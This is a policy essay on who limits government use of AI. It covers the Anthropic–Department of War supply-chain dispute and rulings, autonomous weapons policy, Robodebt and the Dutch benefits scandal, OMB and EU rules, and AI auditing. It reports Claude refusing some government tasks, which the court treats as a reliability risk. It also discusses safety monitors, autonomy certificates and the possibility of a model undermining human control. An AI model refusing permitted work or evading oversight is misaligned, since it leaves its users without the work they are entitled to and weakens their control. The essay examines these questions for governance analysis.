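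American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

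That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the department needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

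Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

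### What the contract terms could do

Anthropic couldn't have enforced its terms by technical means. Once it had delivered a model, it couldn't see the department's prompts, change the model, or shut it down. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

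The terms could still have had some effect. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who knows that a use is forbidden may not try it. If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next model, but only after the harm had occurred.

Claude's training is a separate safeguard, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even when its developer can't see how it is being used. The department tests each model before using it and can find many of these refusals in advance, but no test covers every prompt. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

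The government changed its explanation of the danger. Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the San Francisco court detailed evidence that it couldn't, and the government didn't dispute that evidence. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. But the department decides whether to install a new model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

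The government had a better argument about reliability. A model can refuse a soldier's urgent request even if nobody at the company interferes with it. Michael also stated that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. The San Francisco court treated this as an offer of flexibility rather than a demand to approve operations, but it would have been a bad procedure either way, because a commander facing incoming missiles couldn't wait for the company to answer.

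### The two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two similar laws. The company challenged one designation in San Francisco, along with the orders of 27 February. It had to challenge the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress lets only that court review such decisions. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. A month later, two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruled for the government.

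| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
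| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it get fair notice and a chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation and the February orders are unlawful | The exclusion stands |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. According to Lawfare, Congress passed that law in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get into classified networks.

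The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" and uses the broader verb "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority found this ample evidence of a risk that the law covers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

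The dispute over the operation looks minor in the San Francisco record. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, but nobody at the company tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think Anthropic's conduct met even the broader definition. At the hearing in May, Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, while Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

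If an open restriction counts as manipulation, as the majority reads the law, the government could exclude many suppliers without suspecting any of them of bad faith. Many products have built-in limits that their makers disclose, such as a mapping program that won't show certain sites. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the congressional record described different threats. The law still requires the department to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But those findings protect suppliers only if courts examine them closely.

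### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but doesn't oblige the government to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The courts therefore had to decide whether the department had reacted to Anthropic's public criticism or to its refusal to sign.

Lin asked whether speech had been a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have acted the same way without it. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also kept negotiating after the designation, and the government had discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work.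 Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and didn't really fear sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation. Katsas and Rao reviewed only the exclusion, whereas Lin also had to consider Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Those measures are much harder to explain as a contract dispute, and the government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban.

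The evidence about the narrower exclusion is mixed. Lin gave weight to the department's acceptance of the same restrictions for two years. But the department had not yet asked Anthropic to remove them, so its earlier tolerance doesn't show how it would have reacted to a quiet refusal. The memorandum's complaints about the press are more damaging to the government, because they appear in the document meant to explain the security risk.

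The process was also poor. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the department's rules under § 3252 assign that task to its intelligence under secretary. The four-page assessment didn't discuss any milder measure. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's mistake about how Claude works if anyone had shown the company the memorandum first. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough for the exclusion it was reviewing.

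### What the rulings leave open

Both rulings can apply at once because they concern different orders. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence contracts. Other agencies may still use Claude, and contractors may use it for unrelated work. For example, an aircraft maker could use it to plan airline maintenance, but not to write software for a fighter jet under a defence contract.

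On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November and recorded no settlement. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

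Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or which kinds of AI surveillance of Americans are legal. They also did not decide whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, because Hegseth only threatened to use it. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. The lawsuits were mostly about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, beyond switching to another vendor.

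### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon find the targets.

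Developers must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators must have training and clear controls, and lawyers must review the weapon. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before use. The under secretary for research and engineering takes part in the first approval, and Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic.

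Some systems don't need these approvals, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden missile or drone attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

The defensive exception exists because a human may be unable to approve shots fast enough to stop an attack. Suppose 100 drones will reach a ship in two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot. The operator could approve only 12 shots before the drones arrived. Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" could cause trouble here if the parties disagreed about whether it covered a ship's defences.

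The directive covers only weapons, not surveillance. Under its definition, a program that recommends targets for a person to approve isn't an autonomous weapon. But if the person approves nearly everything, as Claude Code users did with permission requests, the program may differ little from one in practice. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is the department's own policy. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but Congress doesn't have to approve it.

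### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns or would ever hold a veto. OpenAI announced a deal with the department hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI later published parts of the contract, which allows all lawful purposes but says the department won't use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This promise adds less than it first appears to, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require a person to approve a strike. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

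OpenAI argued that its deal was safer than a longer list of prohibitions. It said the contract held the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if the government later relaxed them. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and planned to run the models in the cloud, with its security-cleared staff involved. If these safeguards work as described, OpenAI could notice and block some misuse that Anthropic would not have seen. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press and later became part of the court record. Neither company is a neutral judge of the other's contract, and outsiders can't inspect the classified work.

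Other companies seem to have accepted similar terms. According to press reports, xAI agreed in February to all lawful uses in classified systems. Google's contract for classified work, reported in April, was said to discourage domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto lawful operations. Such a clause states a shared intention, but the government decides whether it has been followed.

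So a single company's refusal could only force the department to choose a different model, not prevent either use. That may still have helped if Claude was the most capable model available, as Hegseth's praise for its "exquisite capabilities" suggests. But the benefit shrinks as competitors catch up, and refusing could do harm if the replacement is less reliable.

### Who should have the last word

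The democratic case for public control is especially strong here because the Constitution puts elected leaders in charge of the armed forces. A company that can forbid a military use because it fears mass surveillance could also forbid one because its investors dislike a war. It could also drop a limit without asking anyone, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training.

Company limits could also be hard to manage in practice, because a military system might combine models from several companies, each with its own forbidden uses and definitions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. In Thayer's view, a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but shouldn't expect to do the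 work and keep that control. This is a fair objection to vague terms and telephone approvals. It is less persuasive against a clear limit that both sides accept before the work begins, since the department can plan around the limit or buy something else.

Anthropic replied partly on engineering grounds, saying that its training and testing showed Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If a tyre maker refused to sell the air force its car tyres because they would burst on an aircraft, few people would call that a veto over military policy. The department can run its own tests, as Directive 3000.09 requires, but it may not know a model's weaknesses as well as the developer does.

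This argument justifies a warning, and perhaps a refusal to sell, but it would no longer apply once a model became reliable enough. It also fits surveillance less well than weapons. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main objection was that such surveillance would be wrong. Making the model more accurate wouldn't resolve that objection and might make the problem worse.

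The surveillance dispute shows why "lawful" may be too weak a limit. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. American agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In the past, the labor needed to read all this material protected most people. If an analyst needs an hour to profile one person, profiling 260 million adults would take 130,000 analysts a full year, at 2,000 hours each. If an AI system could build each profile for ten cents, the whole job would cost $26 million, and a practical barrier to surveillance would be gone even if the law hadn't changed.

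According to Fox News, a department spokesperson said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's two limits would have barely constrained the department in the near term. It mainly objected to letting a supplier write them. A future administration might want something different, so the department has reason to resist a permanent restriction and its critics have reason to want one.

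The two sides' claims are compatible up to a point, since a company can decide what to sell and explain why publicly, and the government can decide what to buy. Neither power requires the government to damage the company's unrelated business. If officials can do such damage, companies that know about a danger have a reason to keep quiet. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That would also hurt voters, who learned about the "any lawful use" policy largely because Anthropic objected to it.

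### Whether Congress could set the limits

A law would avoid the main weaknesses of a usage policy. It would apply to every supplier and to models the government built itself, and it would have the democratic authority that a company lacks. Congressional committees and inspectors general can also demand classified records, whereas Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts.

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict three military uses of AI: killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, domestic mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons. The first two restrictions closely resemble Anthropic's limits.

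The difficult part is defining terms such as "human authorisation", which could mean that a person approves each target or that a commander approves a mission in which the weapon chooses many targets. The first meaning would leave the ship in the earlier example nearly defenceless unless Congress added an exception. The second might permit much of what the bill's supporters want to prevent. Congress could start with Directive 3000.09, which already has a defensive exception, and write its testing and approval rules into law so that the department couldn't drop them on its own. It could also require a report to Congress whenever an official waives a review.

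A law limiting surveillance would have to cover data the government buys as well as data it collects. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never passed it. The bill would have closed one of the gaps that worried Amodei, whichever company's model the government used, though it wasn't about AI.

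Congress may do nothing to limit military uses of AI. It has struggled to pass any AI safety law, and a president can veto one that limits the military. Secrecy would also make a new law hard to enforce, though a private contract would be even harder. Company limits are therefore most useful as a temporary measure, until lawmakers decide on a rule or show that they won't.

Congress could also settle the argument over "manipulate". It could state that officials may blacklist a supplier for openly refusing a contract term, or it could limit § 4713 to covert or hostile acts and leave the department to replace an uncooperative supplier through ordinary purchasing rules.

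## Who limits AI that civilian agencies use on the public?

The Department of Defense writes its own rules for autonomous weapons, and civilian agencies often set the limits on their own systems too. A welfare or immigration agency may decide how much its software does alone, run that software, and handle complaints about it. In the earlier model, a public agency was too cautious because people blamed it for accidents. An agency that deploys its own system can behave more like the company in that model, because it keeps the savings while the people it wrongly accuses bear the harm.

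### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches one by one. Under Robodebt, software calculated many of the debts, and people had to prove they didn't owe the money.

The calculation used income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone had no income for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging would show an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden $13,000 while claiming benefits.

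Mortgage Business reports that Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme was part of a package meant to save $1.5 billion over five years, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists $971 million in costs to government agencies and a $1.2 billion legal settlement. Much of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

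The department's officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, says public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the department didn't appeal, so no higher court set a precedent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, also investigated in 2017. Canberra Daily reports that an anti-corruption watchdog later found that a senior official had misled the Ombudsman, but didn't have enough admissible evidence to refer the matter for prosecution.

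A lawsuit ended the scheme. In November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. The court then ruled that the debt in that case was unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that reviewers weren't told why an application had scored highly.

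Officials and the law caused much of the harm. The authority often demanded a full year's benefits back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. It also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, so it is unclear how many victims the model flagged. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It first set aside about €500 million for compensation, but the cost has grown to several billion.

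In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers warned that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. That year the national ombudsman also criticised its treatment of 232 families. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The parents' lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament kept raising the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned the next month.

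### Why the lesson may still apply

Both systems were much simpler than today's AI models. Robodebt averaged income using basic arithmetic, and a modern model might well have detected that a person's income varied over the year. But better software wouldn't have made the debts lawful or forced officials to listen to people who objected.

The fault can lie in a system's design, as in the earlier police dispatch example. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that reviewing individual decisions doesn't fix the cause when a system is working as designed.

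Elections don't reliably correct this either. In a passage reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the head of the Robodebt inquiry wrote that welfare fraud was minuscule and anti-welfare rhetoric was "easy populism". A government can gain votes by being tough on an unpopular group, even if its software wrongly accuses many of them.

### The American rules for agencies

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for AI in civilian agencies. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, detecting benefit fraud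 and assessing the risk posed by immigrants.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an impact assessment. An employee who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate". If a system didn't meet these requirements by 3 April 2026, the agency had to stop using it.

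The rules have several exceptions. Limited pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding that it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The same officer's job includes promoting AI within the agency. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules.

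The memorandum doesn't generally require agencies to tell people that AI was involved, and someone unaware of it may not know what to appeal. It also states that it creates no rights for the public. It excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so a formula like Robodebt's might not count as AI.

### What agencies reported in 2026

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI in agencies' inventories for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. Agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use. The inventories came out before the April deadline, however, and agencies may have tested systems without reporting it.

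By April, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Energy had exempted its two deployed high-impact uses, including a version of Microsoft's Copilot, by reclassifying them. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not published updates.

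Reclassifying a system may be reasonable. An office assistant that drafts emails probably isn't the principal basis for anything important. But an agency that classifies its own system has an obvious reason to choose the less demanding classification. Tech Policy Press reports that Homeland Security listed 55 uses as high-impact and decided that another 49 were not, although OMB presumes that they are. One of the 49 was ELITE, a tool that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) choose which neighbourhoods to raid.

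Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot" status and deleted the information about its safeguards, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The department gave no reason for the change.

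ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to predict whether immigrants under supervision would abscond. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that the score depended partly on how closely ICE was already monitoring someone, so closer monitoring could raise a person's score, which could then justify even closer monitoring. Mackler also cites records released after a lawsuit showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23.

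Other parts of the government have pushed for both looser and stricter classification of AI uses as high-impact. In August the federal personnel office advised that some tools for evaluating job applicants probably weren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). A month later, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency, which had reported no high-impact uses, to classify them better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

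Staff cuts may weaken the rules further. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the Department of Agriculture, as saying that the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved. Rojas would still restrict what agents can access and monitor them continuously. These safeguards may be enough for maintaining a computer network, but a family that has lost its benefits needs someone with time to read its file. The experiments described earlier found that reviewers miss many errors even when there are enough of them.

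### Public deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives public bodies more duties than it gives most private deployers. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Before using such a system, a public body must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national authority. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database, where entries for policing and migration are closed to the public.

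| | US: OMB memorandum | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Form | White House policy, which a president can replace | Legislation |
| Check before use | Tests and an impact assessment, reviewed inside the agency | Rights assessment, sent to a national authority |
| What affected people get | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Notice that the system is used, and often an explanation of its role in the decision |
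| Who enforces it | The agency itself, with reports to OMB | National authorities |
| Status | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 | Main duties start in December 2027 |

The European rules put more of the checking outside the agency, but they have gaps. The national authority receives the rights assessment but doesn't have to approve it. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover Robodebt's formula either. It would probably cover the Dutch model, which learned from data.

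European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The law also applied to the Dutch tax authority, which the country's data protection regulator fined €2.75 million in 2021, partly for its use of nationality data. By then the government had resigned over the scandal.

### Conditions on what agencies buy

An agency can also set limits when it buys a system. Brookings found that contractors helped build 72% of the deployed federal systems for which agencies reported who built them. Santoro wants a supplier to show how its product meets the required limits before it wins the contract. A benefits office could require, for example, that a fraud model send every proposed benefit cut to a person, shut off if its error rate passes 2%, and not use nationality. The agency has the most leverage before it buys, because the supplier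 wants the sale and nobody depends on the product yet.

The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to test products in real conditions and to consider contract terms for continued monitoring. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had set no specific requirements for it. Agencies have a harder time imposing limits on a product that their staff already use.

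Procurement also can't fix an agency's own bad intentions. The agency writes the conditions and can decide not to enforce them, while a benefit claimant usually has no rights under the contract. In Robodebt, the department itself designed the unlawful calculation. (Military contracts, discussed earlier, raise the opposite problem of a supplier that wants limits the government rejects.)

### Approval by Congress

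O'Keefe proposes a much stronger outside check in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (Institute for Law and AI, 2026). Congress would approve the government's most dangerous AI systems one by one, somewhat as the Senate confirms senior officials.

A president depends on people to carry out orders. Civil servants can object, leak or refuse, partly because they can be prosecuted for breaking the law. An AI system might do the work of a whole department without any of these restraints, so O'Keefe thinks its design could matter as much as who heads the department. Congress can judge a particular system, though it can't write rules in advance for every design choice.

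The process would work as follows:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and bans AI from them by default.
2. It exempts testing, and lower-risk classes such as narrow AI systems built for one kind of task.
3. An agency that wants to use anything else develops and tests it, then the president sends Congress a proposal covering the system's design, test results, safeguards, users and permitted purposes.
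4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that allows that system and specifies which later modifications are acceptable.

Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties. A new congressional office would employ technical experts to examine the proposals.

### Delay, secrecy and party politics

AI changes faster than Congress acts. If Congress took a year to approve a system and its supplier released a new model every three months, the approved model would be four versions old by the time agencies could use it. O'Keefe would let Congress authorise routine changes, such as security fixes, in advance. But replacing the underlying model could change the system's behaviour a lot, and if Congress had to approve every replacement, agencies might be stuck with worse software.

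O'Keefe concedes that gridlock is a reasonable worry, but replies that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. If Congress does nothing, an agency can usually go ahead now, but would have to wait under O'Keefe's plan. Which rule is better depends largely on whether delaying a useful system is worse than allowing a harmful one. Making the agency wait seems right for a system that chooses whom to prosecute, since a government could use it against its opponents and courts rarely accept selective prosecution as a defence. It would be a bad rule for software that schedules appointments, so the list of protected uses would have to be short.

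Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing how an investigative system works could help criminals avoid it, and some proposals would be classified. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the new office would have secure computers and staff with security clearances. The staff could inspect a secret system, but voters still couldn't judge whether their representatives had been right to approve it.

Party politics could cause Congress to approve too many systems or too few. A hostile majority might block a useful system to embarrass the president, while a friendly one might approve a dangerous system without much scrutiny. O'Keefe would give each party its own experts in the new office, and some shared staff. The minority could then explain a proposal's flaws, but it couldn't stop the majority from passing it. A bad approval would also be hard to reverse, because the president could veto a repeal. O'Keefe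 suggests expiry dates for approvals of particularly risky systems, and it would make sense to put one in every approval.

The plan would probably not have stopped either benefits scandal, because O'Keefe's suggested protected uses don't include benefits and the exemption for narrow AI could cover a fraud score. For systems like these, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body empowered to monitor and audit them. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to challenge decisions, and let independent experts examine their algorithms. An outside expert who saw Robodebt's formula could have found the flaw without waiting for a court case.

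## Can auditors and outside evaluators do the checking?

An outside expert's warning about Robodebt would have helped only if someone with power had acted on it. Many proposals for AI depend on such experts, with a government deciding what a system must achieve and private bodies checking whether it does. Private bodies can afford specialists that regulators can't, but they may depend on the companies they check.

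### Three designs

A third-party audit is a check by an organisation separate from both the company and the regulator. Typically, a law or contract sets a standard, the company hires an auditor and opens its records, and the auditor reports whether the company meets the standard. Illinois will require such audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the companies that signed the September accord promised to arrange their own. An auditor normally can't stop a product, so a regulator, a customer or the company's board has to act on the report.

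Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a bigger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.) Their design works as follows:

1. The government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. Private firms apply for licences to regulate, and must show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
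3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, tests its clients' systems and penalises violations.
5. The government monitors the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Hadfield and Freedman later proposed a version in which licensed "independent verification organizations" design and run the tests. A bill in Ohio would give developers a legal reason to use these organizations, because a court would presume that a developer who submitted to verification had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise.

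The third design limits autonomy directly. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent will not exceed, say, level 3. The issuer runs its own private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for changes. If the developer later adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, it must renew the certificate.

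A tester would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then adding more human help in each round until it passed. Suppose the pass mark is 90% of tasks. An agent that completes 70% alone, 82% with a person approving its actions and 93% with a person also giving advice would be at level 3. This test measures how much help the agent needs to do well, but it does not prove that the agent will never act with less help.

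| | Third-party audit | Licensed private regulators | Autonomy certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Usually the company | The company, from a licensed list | Not specified |
| Who pays | Usually the company | The company | Not specified |
| Who can withdraw permission | A regulator, if the law gives it that power | The private regulator, for a client; the government, for the private regulator | A change to the agent can invalidate the certificate, but nobody has a stated power to revoke it |

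A certificate is also a weak guide to how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues note that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do something harmful, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests, so the two levels may differ less in practice than on the certificate.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

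*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to be audited under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

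Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people.

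Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations. The average effect was small, but the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Without that threat, plants would have had much less reason to clean up in response to an honest audit.

The experiment changed the assignment, the pay and the re-checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring a known pollutant with standard instruments, an advantage that AI auditors lack. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. For now, auditors may do better with concrete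 questions, such as whether a company ran a promised test or whether anyone responded to an alarm.

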